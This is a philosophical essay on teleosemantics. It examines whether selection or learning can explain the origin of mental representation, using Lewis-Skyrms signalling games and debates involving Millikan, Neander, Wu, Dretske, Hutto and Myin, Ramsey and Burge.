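It is less clear that a thermostat represents anything. One part responds to the temperature and another acts on the result, and people keep making thermostats because earlier ones kept rooms warm. On a definition like Millikan's, that may well be enough for representation. Shea accepts functions that come from design, but he also requires a system to produce its outcome in response to a range of inputs. In his example, a plant that closes its flowers only when the temperature changes fails this test, while one that also closes them when the light changes just about passes. A thermostat with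 a single sensor would seem to fail for the same reason as the first plant. Critics such as Michael Rescorla think Shea's requirements are still too weak.

Whoever is right about the thermostat, its feedback loop can't be the deciding factor, because the lid on a pan of boiling water is part of a feedback loop too. Steam pressure lifts the lid, some steam escapes, the pressure drops, the lid falls back, and the cycle repeats. The lid's position varies with the pressure, the pressure controls it from moment to moment, and its movement changes the pressure. Yet nobody thinks that the lid represents the pressure. If the thermostat does represent the temperature, the difference between the two probably has to do with what people made the thermostat's parts to do.

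The main versions of teleosemantics require that something use the representation, but they don't require feedback. Millikan discusses a hen that calls her chicks when she finds food. The call performs its function if the chicks come and eat, even if the hen never notices whether they came.

### Stakes and felt experience

Stakes are harder to set aside, because many theories of function refer to survival or reproduction. Neander defines a physiological function as something earlier items did that contributed to the inclusive fitness of an organism's ancestors (their success in passing on their genes, including through relatives). On this definition, something must have been at stake for the ancestors. But suppose a laboratory feeds a frog through a tube and never lets it breed. The frog gains nothing by catching a fly, yet its visual system has the same function as any other frog's, and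 the system's signals can still be right or wrong.

Millikan broadens the idea further by describing a function, very roughly, as the survival value of a type of thing that gets reproduced, so words and screwdrivers can have functions too. Some other versions tie functions to the organism's own good. Bence Nanay says, roughly, that a trait's function is to do whatever would contribute to its owner's fitness, and Gualtiero Piccinini defines functions as regular contributions to goals such as survival and reproduction. Whether content requires stakes therefore depends on the theory of function. Organisational accounts make the strongest case that it does, because they define functions by how a living system maintains itself.

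There is less reason to think that teleosemantics presupposes a felt encounter. Cojocariu requires one for grounding. He describes a child's experience of cats as a pattern of encounters, full of feeling and concern, that exists before the child learns the word "cat". Yet he also cites with approval the idea that all organisms have basic grounding. If grounding requires experience, this seems to imply that bacteria have experience. Some philosophers would accept that, but it is much more controversial than anything teleosemanticists say about magnetosomes.

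Papineau holds that nonconscious states can represent just as fully as conscious ones, and that being conscious isn't what makes a conscious state represent. Someone who disagrees can object using Davidson's accidental double. If consciousness depends only on what is inside a body at a given moment, the double is conscious as soon as it forms. It may then have a sensation of red, and it is hard to see how it could have that sensation without it seeming to the double that something is red. That looks like a state with content, which the double isn't supposed to have under teleosemantics.

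The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two responses to this problem. Dretske denies that consciousness depends only on what is inside the body, while Neander and Papineau deny that a conscious being must have states with content. Both positions are hard to accept for the many people who find the double's experience of red a convincing example. But a critic who says that content needs felt experience has to defend a view about consciousness that these philosophers reject, and the frog's success in catching flies doesn't settle that dispute.

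### What the theory takes for granted

Teleosemantics still presupposes some connection with the world. Millikan requires past successes, Shea requires exploitable relations, and Neander requires ancestors that were already sensitive to the thing represented. These are all forms of covariation or causal influence, and most of them can lie in the past.

Selection partly explains real-time control in creatures that have it. The process that gave the frog's signal its function also produced the frog's present coupling to flies. Physics explains why a magnet turns in a magnetic field, and selection explains why the bacterium has magnets that lead it to water it can live in.

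## Whether selection can explain the first representations

Selection can explain how the frog's visual system came to track flies so well, because at each stage the frogs with better wiring ate more. But if a state needs a history of selection before it can represent anything, there must have been a time when nothing in the frog's lineage represented anything. Wu calls the change from that condition "representation genesis" and argues that teleosemantics can't explain it.

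### Wu's argument

Wu accepts natural selection itself, which involves no representation. But for teleosemantics, a state represents only if some mechanism uses it to guide behaviour, and if selection favoured a state because it guided behaviour well, something was already using it as a guide. Wu wants an explanation of how a lineage first came to have mechanisms that use states in this way, and an explanation that starts from selection for good guidance already assumes such use. Explaining the earlier use in the same terms just moves the question to a still earlier use. Calling the use innate doesn't help either, since one can then ask how the animal's ancestors acquired it.

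The states Wu has in mind must do more than carry information, as smoke does about fire. They have three marks:

- **Target-directedness:** the state stands for some feature of the world or of the system, and what it stands for, rather than its physical make-up, makes it the state it is.
- **Content-sensitive use:** what the system does with the state depends on what the state is about.
- **Possible error:** the state can occur without the thing it represents, and this counts as a failure within the system's own organisation, not just in the judgement of an observer.

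A theory of how representational states first arose would have to meet two conditions. First, it must not rely on any concept that presupposes that the system already had such states. Second, the concepts it does use must make the change intelligible, so that it doesn't look arbitrary. Wu examines five frameworks, including teleosemantics, and concludes that none of them meets the first condition.

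Wu grants the obvious objection that every explanation has to stop somewhere, but thinks it matters where. A mechanism that already uses representations is an example of what the theory is supposed to explain, unlike the gene in classical genetics.

Wu also considers the objection that the three marks set an unfairly high standard for theories. Wu replies that none of the marks requires sophisticated reasoning, and that the theories themselves are committed to states of this kind. This reply is less secure than it seems, because Wu's introduction
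describes the target as states that support rule-governed inference and the combination of concepts, but Wu later treats these abilities as typical signs of such states, not requirements. A frog's signal for food might meet the later standard but surely not the earlier one.

Wu cites two teleosemanticists in support, Millikan and Shea. According to Wu, Millikan's *Varieties of Meaning* sets origins aside and offers a "synchronic" account, one that assigns content to the states of a system as it now stands. "Synchronic" is an odd word for a theory on which content depends on history. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that Millikan's theory requires natural selection or individual learning to have designed the producer and the consumer to cooperate. Wu also reports that Shea's *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018) requires whatever carries a content to belong to a suitable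 architecture. But requiring a suitable architecture isn't the same as requiring one that already represents, and Wu adds that further step.

The step depends on what it means to use a state as a guide. Suppose a nerve makes an animal's jaws snap whenever it fires, and the jaws otherwise stay still. In a weak sense, the jaws use the firing as a guide, and a physiologist could describe that arrangement without mentioning content. In a stronger sense, to use the firing as a guide is to treat it as standing for food, which seems to involve representation. Selection can act on the weaker kind of use, because an animal whose jaws snap at the right moments eats more, whatever the firing stands for.

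Artiga's senders and receivers use states in the weaker sense, since one mechanism's output simply serves as the other's input. Such a pair could exist before either mechanism had a function. Selection could later give them functions, and only then would the state between them count as a representation. If this order is possible, the initial use isn't representational, and by Wu's classification the theory has explanatory dependence rather than a vicious presupposition.

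Wu also replies that a physical description of the nerve and the jaws gives us the material for representation but doesn't explain why any of the states count as representations. But teleosemanticists can explain this by saying that the states meet their definition of representation. Someone may reject that definition, perhaps because it counts too many states as representations, but that is a different objection from saying that it assumes what it should explain.

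### The first animal with a prey detector

The first animal in the frog's lineage with a working prey detector might have gained it through a mutation that connected cells responding to small moving shadows to the muscles that snap its jaws. The animal would have caught more insects than its siblings, and the connection would have worked as well as the one its descendants inherited.

On the standard theory, the firing of those cells has no content, because none of this animal's ancestors had the detector. If the animal snaps at a drifting seed, it gets no food, but its detector hasn't misrepresented anything.

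Pietroski imagines creatures called kimu, whose pleasure in red things leads them uphill, away from their predators. The first kimu with the mutation that causes this pleasure walks up the hill and survives, just as its descendants will. On Millikan's theory, its brain state doesn't yet represent a place without predators, because no earlier kimu escaped by having that state. The state doesn't represent red either, which will seem stranger to anyone who, like Pietroski, thinks the creature sees red and wants more of it.

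It's also hard to say when content begins. The first animal's offspring might satisfy Millikan's definition of a function, if they inherited the detector and their parent lived to breed because of it. Neander's definition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, also requires selection of the genotype behind the trait. That seems to require competition with animals that lack the trait, and may take longer. Either way, a parent and child could have the same wiring, but only the child's would produce representations. Davidson's accidental double raises the same problem, but one can dismiss the double as a fantasy, whereas every inherited trait must have had first bearers.

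A defender can weaken the result by pointing out that a good prey detector is unlikely to appear in a single mutation. The cells that respond to moving shadows might already have had the function of making the animal flinch, so that the new connection extended an old system. Content need not then have appeared at a sharp moment, just as there was no first frog. This reply helps with the frog's prey detector, but if we trace the history back far enough, we should still reach a useful response that no earlier response of its kind had helped to preserve.

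The case of the first animal therefore partly supports the critic, because the animal was usefully coupled to its world before its detector's signals had any content. Since those signals weren't yet true or false, their truth can't explain the animal's first meals.

The critic can't conclude from this that the coupling is the content. A banknote has to be printed before a central bank issues it as money, but it doesn't follow that being money is the same as being printed paper. To show that the coupling was already content, the critic would need a standard that makes the snap at the seed a mistake. The animal's present need for food might supply one, but that would be an alternative account of the norm, which the coupling alone doesn't provide.

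### What selection explains about a trait's origin

If mutation made the first detector, selection may seem only to have spread it. Elliott Sober and Karen Neander disagreed about whether selection ever explains more than a trait's spread.

In *The Nature of Selection* (1984), Sober compares natural selection to admitting children to a classroom only if they can read at a certain level. The admissions policy explains why everyone in the room can read at that level, but it doesn't explain why any particular child can. That depends on how the child learned to read. Likewise, selection explains why a population consists of frogs with good prey detectors, but a particular frog has its detector because of the genes it inherited and how it developed.

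Neander replied, in papers from 1988 onward, that this leaves out cumulative selection, in which selection at one stage changes which new traits are likely to arise at the next. Suppose a good detector requires two mutations, each of which occurs once in a million births. If one animal carries the first mutation and has a single offspring, the chance that the offspring also acquires the second is one in a million. If selection has spread the first mutation to a thousand animals that each have one offspring, the chance that at least one of those offspring acquires the second is about one in a thousand. Selection has made the combination about a thousand times more likely to arise, even though it didn't cause the second mutation. It therefore helps explain why complex detectors exist at all, as well as why they are common.

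Neander seems right about complex traits, though Sober could accept the calculation and still hold that it is about populations. But her point is limited as an account of how representation began, because cumulative selection needs a first step that is already worth keeping. It can explain a modern frog's sophisticated coupling to its world, but not the earliest useful response.

Sober's point about individuals also matters to teleosemantics because of Millikan's definition. Under that definition, an item exists because earlier items performed its function. If selection explains nothing about why an individual frog has its wiring, this may sound false of that frog's wiring. Teleosemanticists can answer that they are explaining why wiring of this type exists, or that the frog wouldn't exist if its ancestors had starved. Dretske took the difficulty more seriously and looked for a process that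 changes the individual itself.

### Learning that gives an indicator a job

In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), Dretske distinguishes triggering causes from structuring causes. A triggering cause sets off an event, while a structuring cause creates the arrangement that lets the trigger have that effect. When a visitor presses a doorbell, the press triggers the ring. The electrician's earlier work is the structuring cause, because it explains why pressing that button rings a bell rather than opening the garage.

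Dretske applies this distinction to learning. Suppose a rat is in a box where pressing a lever brings food only while a light is on. The light causes a state, C, in the rat's brain. At first C has no particular effect on the rat's paws. The rat presses the lever now and then, and gets food if the light is on. The reward strengthens the connection between C and pressing, until C reliably makes the rat press.

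From then on, C triggers each press. The structuring cause is the rat's training, in which C came to control pressing because it indicated that the light was on. If C had occurred at random, rewards would have followed it no more often than they followed other states, and learning wouldn't have singled it out. Because learning "recruited" C, in Dretske's term, for what it indicates, C has the function of indicating the light. If a reflection from a passing watch later triggers C, C misrepresents.

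This seems to directly answer the claim that teleosemantics presupposes the use of a state as a guide. Before the training, nothing in the rat used C to guide lever presses, and the training explains how that use arose. Wu, discussing Dretske, objects that the learning already requires "the relevant causal-functional architecture". The learning does require that C respond to the light, that the rat be able to press the lever, and that food strengthen whatever connections were recently active. But none of these requirements obviously involves representation, and unless one can show that they do, there is little reason to think that presupposing them is vicious.

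The effect of the food is the most doubtful case. If food strengthens a connection only because some state in the rat's brain represents food as having arrived, then Dretske has explained one representation with the help of another. But the effect could be simple chemistry, with a substance released during eating altering recently active connections. Even then, the rat's capacity to learn from food has a long evolutionary history, so its training explains how a new state became a representation in an animal that probably already had many representations.

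Dretske's account also limits what innate signals can explain. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he still held in 1988 that a creature must learn in some way to acquire the kind of content that can explain behaviour. A frog's innate signal might have content on this view, but that content wouldn't explain why the frog strikes. Anyone interested in the first representations would want an account that also works for organisms that don't learn.

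### A code that arises without an agreement

Signalling games provide such an account, because the same game can describe either learning or natural selection. The philosopher David Lewis introduced them in a 1969 book on conventions. According to Planer and Godfrey-Smith's *Communication and Representation Understood as Sender-Receiver Coordination* (2020), he wanted to defend the idea that meaning can be conventional, and began with cases like Paul Revere's lanterns, one if by land and two if by sea. In a signalling game, a sender sees the state of the world and produces a signal. A receiver sees only the signal and chooses an act, and the outcome depends on whether the act suits the state.

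Lewis's players choose rationally and understand each other's position, so his version can't explain the first representations. Brian Skyrms later replaced their reasoning with natural selection or simple learning. *Learning to signal* (Argiento, Pemantle and colleagues, 2009) analyses the smallest interesting version, which has two equally likely states, two signals (A and B) and two acts. Both players win if the act matches the state.

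The players learn by drawing balls from urns. The sender has one urn for each state, each starting with one A ball and one B ball. The receiver has one urn for each signal, each starting with one ball for act 1 and one for act 2. In every round, the sender draws from the urn for the current state and sends the signal on the ball. The receiver then draws from the urn for that signal and performs the act on the ball. Both put their balls back. If they win, each adds another ball of the same kind to the urn they used, and if they lose, nothing changes.

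At the start, the signals are useless. Whatever the state, the receiver is equally likely to do either act, so the chance of success is 1/2. Suppose the players then win a round with state 1, signal A and act 1. The sender's urn for state 1 now has two A balls and one B ball, and the receiver's urn for signal A has two balls for act 1 and one for act 2.

In the next round, if the state is 1, the sender sends A with probability 2/3 and B with probability 1/3. The receiver responds correctly with probability 2/3 after A and 1/2 after B, so the chance of success is (2/3 × 2/3) + (1/3 × 1/2) = 11/18. If the state is 2, the sender is equally likely to send either signal. The receiver responds correctly with probability 1/3 after A and 1/2 after B, so the chance of success is (1/2 × 1/3) + (1/2 × 1/2) = 5/12. The average of the two is 37/72, or about 0.514.

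The players have improved slightly overall, although they now do worse in state 2 than they did by guessing. What happens next depends on which combination is rewarded:

| Next win: state, signal, act | Chance of success afterwards |
|---|---|
| 1, A, 1 | 17/32, about 0.531 |
| 2, B, 2 | 5/9, about 0.556 |
| 1, B, 1 | 1/2 |
| 2, A, 2 | 1/2 |

The wins in the last two rows undo the progress, because they make the sender equally likely to send A in both states. About a third of the possible second wins are of this kind, so a code can easily disappear soon after it begins to form.

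A single formula covers all these cases. Let a and b be the numbers of A and B balls in the sender's urn for state 1, and let c and d be the corresponding numbers for state 2. The receiver's urns always contain matching numbers, because the players add their balls together. As a formula in the proof by Argiento and colleagues implies, the chance of success is

1/2 + (ad − bc)² / [2(a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d)].

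The fraction can't be negative, so these players never do worse than chance. It is zero when the sender uses the signals in the same proportions in both states, and it grows as the proportions diverge. A is becoming the signal for state 1 if ad is greater than bc, and for state 2 if ad is smaller.

Argiento and colleagues prove that, with probability one, the proportion of rounds the players win approaches 1. They show that the difference between the sender's two urns grows on average, which leaves two possible long-run outcomes, a perfect code or signals that carry no information. They then show that the uninformative outcome is unstable, because random draws keep disturbing the balance between the urns and the rewards amplify the disturbance. They also prove that the players don't approach a result in which one state or signal accounts for almost none of the wins. From the equal starting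 position, each of the two perfect codes emerges with probability 1/2.

This lets Wu largely meet the two conditions. Neither player begins with a code or any disposition that favours one. The receiver's use of the signals develops along with the sender's, and one can follow the change ball by ball. But the theorem is about the long run and doesn't give the number of rounds the players will need.

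### When the players don't reach a code

The result depends on having only two states, both equally likely. *Evolution in Lewis Signaling Games*, a chapter of Skyrms's 2010 book *Signals*, describes what can happen in an evolving population when one state occurs 90 per cent of the time. Receivers that ignore the signals and always perform the act for the common state succeed 90 per cent of the time. If the senders signal at random, a mutant receiver that acts on the signals succeeds only half the time, so selection removes it. If the states were equally likely, receivers that ignored the signals would also succeed only half the time, and the mutant would be at no disadvantage.

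Argiento and colleagues report simulations in which urn learners get stuck in the same way when the states are unequal. The abstract of Jeffrey Barrett's *Numerical Simulations of the Lewis Signaling Game* (2006) likewise reports that unequal states make such failures more likely, and that some learning rules that also penalise failure make them less likely.

Evolution can move away from an uninformative outcome in several ways. Skyrms cites a calculation by Josef Hofbauer and Simon Huttegger in which small and equal rates of mutation in senders and receivers make that outcome unstable, as long as the more common state has a probability below roughly 0.78. If receivers mutate at twice the rate of senders, it is unstable however unequal the states' probabilities are. Differences in payoffs can also make up for a state's rarity. A predator may be rare, but an animal that fails to notice one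 loses far more than an animal that flees for no reason.

With three or more states, the players can also get stuck with a partial code. The sender might use one signal for both state 1 and state 2, and the other two interchangeably for state 3. The players then succeed two-thirds of the time. Skyrms reports that this happened in 4.7 per cent of one set of evolutionary simulations with three equally likely states. Urn learners do worse, and according to *The efficacy of human learning in Lewis-Skyrms signaling games* (2021), about 9 per cent of their simulated runs fail to reach a perfect code with three states, 21 per cent with four and 59 per cent with eight. Hu, Skyrms and Tarrès prove in *Reinforcement learning in signaling game* (2011) that the expected payoff rises on average and settles down for any number of states and signals, though not always at perfect signalling.

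In 1996, Skyrms wrote that "the emergence of meaning is a moral certainty". He quotes the line at the start of his 2010 chapter and ends by admitting that he was wrong. The admission matters little for representation genesis, because an explanation of how the first representations arose has to show only that they could have arisen from what was there before, and a process that often works is enough for that. Even a partial code lets the receiver do better than it could by ignoring the signals.

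### Whether the signals mean anything

A successful code isn't automatically a set of representations. *Content in Simple Signalling Systems* (Shea, Godfrey-Smith and Cao, 2017) distinguishes two kinds of content that a signal can have. Its informational content is the probability of each state given the signal, provided that the signal changes those probabilities. Its functional content depends on which states help keep the sender and receiver behaving as they do.

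The difference between informational and functional content is clearest when the receiver always does the wrong act. Suppose that the sender uses A only in state 1 and B only in state 2. The signals then have perfect informational content but no functional content, because the arrangement brings no benefit.

A signal has functional content only if some selection process maintains the system at an equilibrium and the receiver responds differently to at least some signals. To find that content, one compares the payoff from the signal in each state with the best average payoff the receiver could get by ignoring signals. In the two-state game that average is 1/2. Once the players have a perfect code, signal A leads to act 1 in state 1, for a payoff of 1. The advantage comes entirely from state 1, so state 1 is the content of A. If every receiver ignores the signals, the signals have no functional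 content.

This also makes falsehood possible. Shea and colleagues describe a game in which males signal their quality to females. High-quality males always send a costly signal and low-quality males sometimes do, while females who see it accept the male half the time. Mating with a low-quality male benefits the male but harms the female. The signal means "high quality" because both sides do better than they would without signals only when the male is of high quality. It is therefore false when a low-quality male sends it. The standard of correctness comes from the payoffs that keep both sides using the signal, not from an observer's interpretation.

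The urn players, though, get closer to the equilibrium but never reach it in a finite number of rounds. If functional content requires reaching the equilibrium, even players who have succeeded in 99 of their last 100 rounds are exchanging signals without content. It seems more sensible to relax the requirement than to accept this.

Birch, in *Propositional content in signalling systems*, instead ties a signal's content to the information it would carry at the nearest equilibrium where different states get different signals, because he thinks the information it actually carries can't account for misrepresentation. On his view, A might mean state 1 as soon as the first win tips the urns that way, when the players are still only slightly better than chance. That seems too early, since another win could tip them back. As in the disagreement over the first animal's offspring, the process is clear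 enough, but the definitions place the start of content at different points in it.

Shea and colleagues suggest that we could regard these properties as "precursors to real semantic properties". They don't claim that the properties amount to everything we mean by content in human thought and language. A theory of thought would still have a good deal to explain, but a theory of the first representations should presumably begin with something this simple.

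### What the models still assume

Signalling games explain how a receiver comes to use a signal, but they take several things for granted:

- **Access to the state:** the sender has a separate urn for each state, so its behaviour can depend on the state from the first round.
- **A range of signals and acts:** the sender can already produce two signals that the receiver can tell apart, and the receiver can already perform an act that suits each state.
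- **A payoff:** some acts are better than others in a given state, and the players' interests overlap enough for both to gain from a code.
- **A process that retains what pays:** successful behaviour becomes more frequent, through reproduction in a population or the addition of balls to an urn.
- **A division of the world into states:** whoever builds the model decides what counts as state 1 and state 2. Shea and colleagues note that William Harms found this troubling enough to define his own model by the sender's sensory states instead.

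In a signaling game, the sender is already coupled to the state of the world, at least in the sense that what it observes covaries with that state. Acts are also already linked to payoffs. The games explain neither connection, so they support the critic who says that teleosemantics needs some contact with the world to start from. But they do explain how sensing and acting come to work together, which Wu says the theory has to presuppose.

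Wu could reply that the players' signals still aren't representations of the right kind, because the receiver responds to the colour of a ball and not to what the signal is about. But any physical mechanism, including a frog's motor system, responds to the physical properties of its input. If content-sensitive use requires more than a response that suits the state and persists for that reason, Wu needs to say what else it requires.

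The mark that requires failure within the system's own organisation raises a similar problem. The urn players arguably have a weak form of it, since a win changes what they are likely to do next and a loss doesn't. A frog whose innate wiring stays the same however many pellets it swallows seems to lack even that. If Wu requires more than the urn players have, the frog fails too, and its signal is one of the states that teleosemanticists set out to explain. Wu could then no longer defend the three marks by saying that teleosemantics is itself committed to states that have them.

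## Whether a function adds anything to a coupling

Suppose a frog strikes twice, first at a fly and then at a lead pellet that an experimenter flicks past it. A physiologist could describe both strikes purely as causes and movements, from the light reaching the frog's eye to the tongue bringing the object back. The frog digests the fly but not the pellet.

A teleosemanticist would usually add that the frog's visual system has the function of signalling food, so its signal was true the first time and false the second. But this doesn't change the physiologist's description of what the neurons do, so it is fair to ask what talk of function and truth adds to the explanation.

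Shea (2013), in *Naturalising Representational Content*, grants that a complete causal account of a system's inner workings, from stimulation at its surface to its movements, need not mention content. He argues that such an account leaves out how the system connects with its surroundings, since it would be equally true of the same wiring in any environment. When the wiring is in a frog in a pond, its states covary with some things in the pond and affect others, and the wiring evolved to do particular things. If content consists of relations like these, it is a real property of the frog's states and not just a convenient way of talking about them.

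However, a critic can extend the causal description beyond the frog's skin to include the fly, the pellet and the chemistry of digestion. The critic can then explain the frog's meal by the fact that there was a fly where the tongue landed. Adding that the signal was true seems only to repeat that there was food there.

The teleosemanticist's description adds a function and a content, and the critic may accept one without the other. The function explains why the frog has this wiring and makes the second strike a failure, not just a different outcome. The content is a condition outside the frog that the signal is supposed to match, so the signal can be true or false.

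Even the function's contribution is controversial. *Evolutionary Causation and Teleosemantics* (2023) defends the view that natural selection is a statistical summary of what happens to individual organisms, not a cause. If so, the paper argues, selected functions can't give content the causal basis that teleosemanticists want. This may matter less than it seems to. Particular frogs lived to breed because they caught particular flies, and those meals can explain the wiring of today's frogs whether or not selection counts as a further cause.

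### Direction without truth

Hutto and Myin accept that a state like the frog's signal has a function but deny that this gives it content. Their "hard problem of content" is to explain, using only what natural science allows, how a state can have truth conditions. They grant that certain things reliably cause the frog's state, that it tends to produce certain responses, and that selection favoured it for both reasons. But in their view, a state can have the function of guiding a response to food without having the function of representing that there is food.

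They therefore propose "teleosemiotics", which keeps the biology of teleosemantics and drops truth conditions. On this view the frog's signal is directed at things in the world, a relation they call "Ur-intentionality", but it doesn't represent them as being any particular way. Only creatures with the social practice of making claims have states that are true or false.

Mann and Pain (2022), in *Teleosemantics and the hard problem of content*, find two separate demands in this argument, that a state with content must be capable of truth and falsity and that it must present its object in one way rather than another. They illustrate the second with a man called Fred, who reads in the newspaper that Mark Twain has died and hardly cares. Later his grocer tells him that Sam Clemens, a well-loved local character, has died, and Fred is upset. He doesn't know that Twain and Clemens were the same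 man. His two beliefs are true in the same circumstances, so their truth conditions don't seem to explain why only one upsets him. Philosophers who follow Gottlob Frege say that the beliefs present the man in different ways. Hutto and Myin argue that selection can't account for such differences, because an object's role in selection is the same however the object is described.

Mann and Pain reply that teleosemantics doesn't need to meet the second demand. In Millikan's later work, people have "unicepts", mental structures that each stand in for one thing and are supposed to help form beliefs about it. Fred has two unicepts for one man, each with its own name and memories, and only one is connected to his affection for Clemens. His beliefs then differ because of how his mind is organised, not because of their content. Whether or not this works for all human thought, it is hard to see why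 a frog's signal would have to be able to present a fly in several ways before it could be false.

Mann and Pain meet the first demand by distinguishing covariation from a mapping that a function defines, since a signal can fail to fit such a mapping. Following Millikan, they add that a theory should explain how a signal can be right by accident. For example, a fault might make the frog's fibres fire just as a fly lands in front of it. The tongue catches the fly, though the fly didn't cause the firing. On Millikan's theory the signal is true, but the frog doesn't succeed in the way its ancestors did. It isn't obvious how a description of the frog's present contact with flies could capture this difference.

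Hutto and Myin could call this lucky guidance without mentioning truth. Mann and Pain worry that the dispute about the frog is only verbal, since both sides accept the same mechanisms, the same correspondence between signals and conditions, and a standard that comes from the mechanisms' functions. Hutto and Myin need that standard because without it Ur-intentionality would be only a disposition to respond. Mann and Pain think the demand about ways of presenting an object makes the dispute more than verbal, but that demand applies more to people like Fred than to frogs.

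Hutto and Myin's account therefore supports Cojocariu less than he supposes. He takes the frog's coupling to the fly to be independent of any function, but their account of how the frog is directed at the fly also depends on a selected function.

### States that only pass a cause along

In *Demands on a representational theory*, the first chapter of *Representation Reconsidered* (2007), the philosopher William Ramsey compares representations to the solid spheres of ancient astronomy. In Ptolemy's system, the stars circled the Earth, and a sphere kept them in position relative to one another. Copernicus made the Earth rotate instead, so nothing needed to hold the stars in place, but he and others kept the spheres. Ramsey thinks something similar has happened in cognitive science. In his view, representations had a real use in theories on which the mind computes with symbols, but many newer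 theories, such as those that model the mind as a network of simple units, use the word for states that do something else.

Ramsey's "job description challenge" requires any theory that posits representations to explain what a state does that makes it a representation, much as biologists could say what genes do and then look for the chemical structures that do it. According to Ramsey, "representation" often means little more than an inner state that helps to cause behaviour. In *Metaphor and Truth*, a review of Ramsey's book, Tonneau (2011) likens many such states to receptors or causal intermediaries. Ramsey argues that if responding to an input and triggering an output were enough to make a state a representation, a theory of the mind without representations would be almost impossible to imagine.

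The frog's signal looks very much like such an intermediary, and so does the tension in a bicycle's brake cable. When the rider squeezes the lever, the cable tightens and the brake pads grip the wheel. People keep making these cables because earlier ones passed on the squeeze, and the lever and pads have functions that fit together. On a sender-receiver definition, the tension might well represent that the rider is squeezing. If the cable jams tight and the rider lets go, the tension is then false. But the jammed cable already explains why the wheel won't turn, and saying that the cable misrepresented the rider adds nothing to that explanation.

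The frog's strike at the pellet is different because no fault in the frog explains the failure. We can explain it only by citing the fact that the pellet wasn't food, and the frog's eye can't detect whether something is food. The signal's job therefore includes matching a condition beyond its immediate cause, which we leave out if we describe the signal as a causal intermediary.

Ramsey could object that matching isn't something the signal *does*, since the fibres fire the same way whether or not there is food. But an accurate map doesn't do anything that an inaccurate one doesn't, and Ramsey accepts that things can represent the way maps do. A map's accuracy affects where its user ends up. Ramsey's case is stronger if it rests on structure. Distances on a map correspond to distances on the ground, and travellers use this correspondence, whereas the frog's signal has very little structure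 to use.

Others have tried to meet Ramsey's challenge by adding conditions. Ward (2026) proposes that a directive state, one that specifies what a system is to do, is a representation only if it can be separated from particular behaviours. *Representation Re-construed* suggests that scientists ascribe receptor representations only to systems they regard as organisms. This would exclude the brake cable, and it resembles Cojocariu's restriction of teleosemantics to coupled organisms. But it only describes when scientists apply the concept of representation. To support his restriction, one would also have to explain what about organisms justifies this practice.

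### Usefulness and accuracy

The philosopher Tyler Burge argues that explaining something by its biological function is different from explaining it by its accuracy. Functions concern what is useful to an organism, while accuracy concerns how things are. Usefulness and accuracy can occur separately. A monkey that hears a false eagle call may look up and notice a ripe fig, and a frog may correctly detect a fly but fail to catch it.

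Teleosemantics allows for both cases because it doesn't define a true signal as one whose response helps the animal. On Millikan's theory, figs play no part in explaining how responding to the call helped earlier monkeys, so the call is still false when responding to it leads a monkey to a fig. The frog's signal is also still true if its tongue misses.

Burge could accept all this and still deny that a standard derived from past usefulness is a standard of accuracy. Mann and Pain discuss an example by John Haugeland that supports Burge. Most of the poisonous butterflies in a certain habitat are yellow, and a species of bird has evolved a detector for yellow that stops it from attacking them. Because of a limitation in its design, the detector also responds to an unusual pattern of red and green stripes, although butterflies with that pattern are generally edible. Haugeland says we can't accuse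 the birds of mistaking the stripes for yellow, because every normal bird of the species responds to the stripes and biology has no standard by which a whole species could be wrong.

A theory like Millikan's seems to provide such a standard, though not the one Haugeland had in mind. The detector helped the birds' ancestors by keeping them away from poison, so on this theory its signal means something like "poisonous". When an edible striped butterfly triggers the signal, the signal is false in every bird of the species, but the birds aren't wrong about the colour. Haugeland thinks that being wrong about such a thing requires a commitment to treating objects as having stable properties, which one can check in more than one way. Mann and Pain reply that this commitment might depend on functions, and that Haugeland doesn't show otherwise. That is a fair reply to an argument that functions can't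 be enough, but it doesn't show how functions could produce the commitment.

Burge also objects that teleosemantics attributes representations too widely. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, he thinks we should attribute representations only where they have a role in distinctively psychological explanations, which in his view rules out plants and bacteria. He thinks representation begins with perceptual constancies. A visual system with size constancy, for example, responds to the size of an approaching object even though the object's image on the retina grows.

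Millikan complains that Burge and Rescorla say functions fall short of true representation without saying clearly what is missing. The complaint seems fairer to Rescorla than to Burge, who at least offers constancy as a mark of representation. Peter Schulte, a teleosemanticist, shows that the theory could adopt Burge's requirement for sensory representations. Functions would still determine what those representations meant, but having the right function would no longer be enough to make a state a representation.

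### Fly, food or moving speck

The philosopher Jerry Fodor argues that selection can't determine what the frog's signal means. He imagines a habitat where flies are the only small, dark, moving things. There, snapping at flies and snapping at moving specks are equally good for frogs. We can therefore describe the detector's function either way, and if content depends on which description we choose, it isn't a natural fact about the frog. That would defeat the programme's purpose, which, according to *Mental representation, naturalism, and teleosemantics*, is to show how a physical agent's states could represent the world "as a matter of objective fact".

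A related problem arises even if flies and specks don't always coincide. Neander imagines a population of antelopes in which selection favours an altered form of haemoglobin. The altered form takes up more oxygen, which lets the antelopes climb to higher ground, where they find better pasture, become healthier and have more offspring. Selection favoured the haemoglobin for this whole chain of effects. Similarly, the frog's detector responded to specks, which helped frogs catch them and so get food. Both the specks' appearance and their nutritional value contributed to the detector's selection.

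Teleosemanticists choose between these properties in different ways. Neander picks the appearance and Millikan picks food. Nicholas Agar includes both, and Manolo Martínez picks the natural kind, something like "fly", that explains why the properties so often occur together. Their proposals differ on whether the fibres' signal is accurate when the frog is facing a lead pellet, an edible beetle that looks like a fly, or a pale, motionless but edible grub that happens to be there when a fault makes the fibres fire.

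| Proposed content | Lead pellet | Beetle | Grub |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, dark, moving thing (Neander) | True | True | False |
| Frog food (Millikan) | False | True | True |
| Small, dark, moving frog food (Agar) | False | True | False |
| Something like a fly (Martínez) | False | False | False |

The frog strikes in all three cases, so we can't tell from its behaviour which proposal is right. Neander and Schulte appeal to mainstream theories of vision, in which the visual system represents an object's surface features before any deeper properties that matter to survival. Neander's content seems more useful for explaining how a frog picks out a speck against its background, and Millikan's for explaining why frogs that strike at specks don't starve. These explanations may not compete, since one is about what the eye can do and the other is about why the whole prey-catching system succeeds.

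Bergman accepts that the frog's signal has no single determinate content. He compares this to vagueness and argues that we have good reason to think human beliefs don't have the same problem. If he is right, functions add less precision than many teleosemanticists hoped, but they still rule things out, since each of the four proposals in the table makes some of the frog's signals false.

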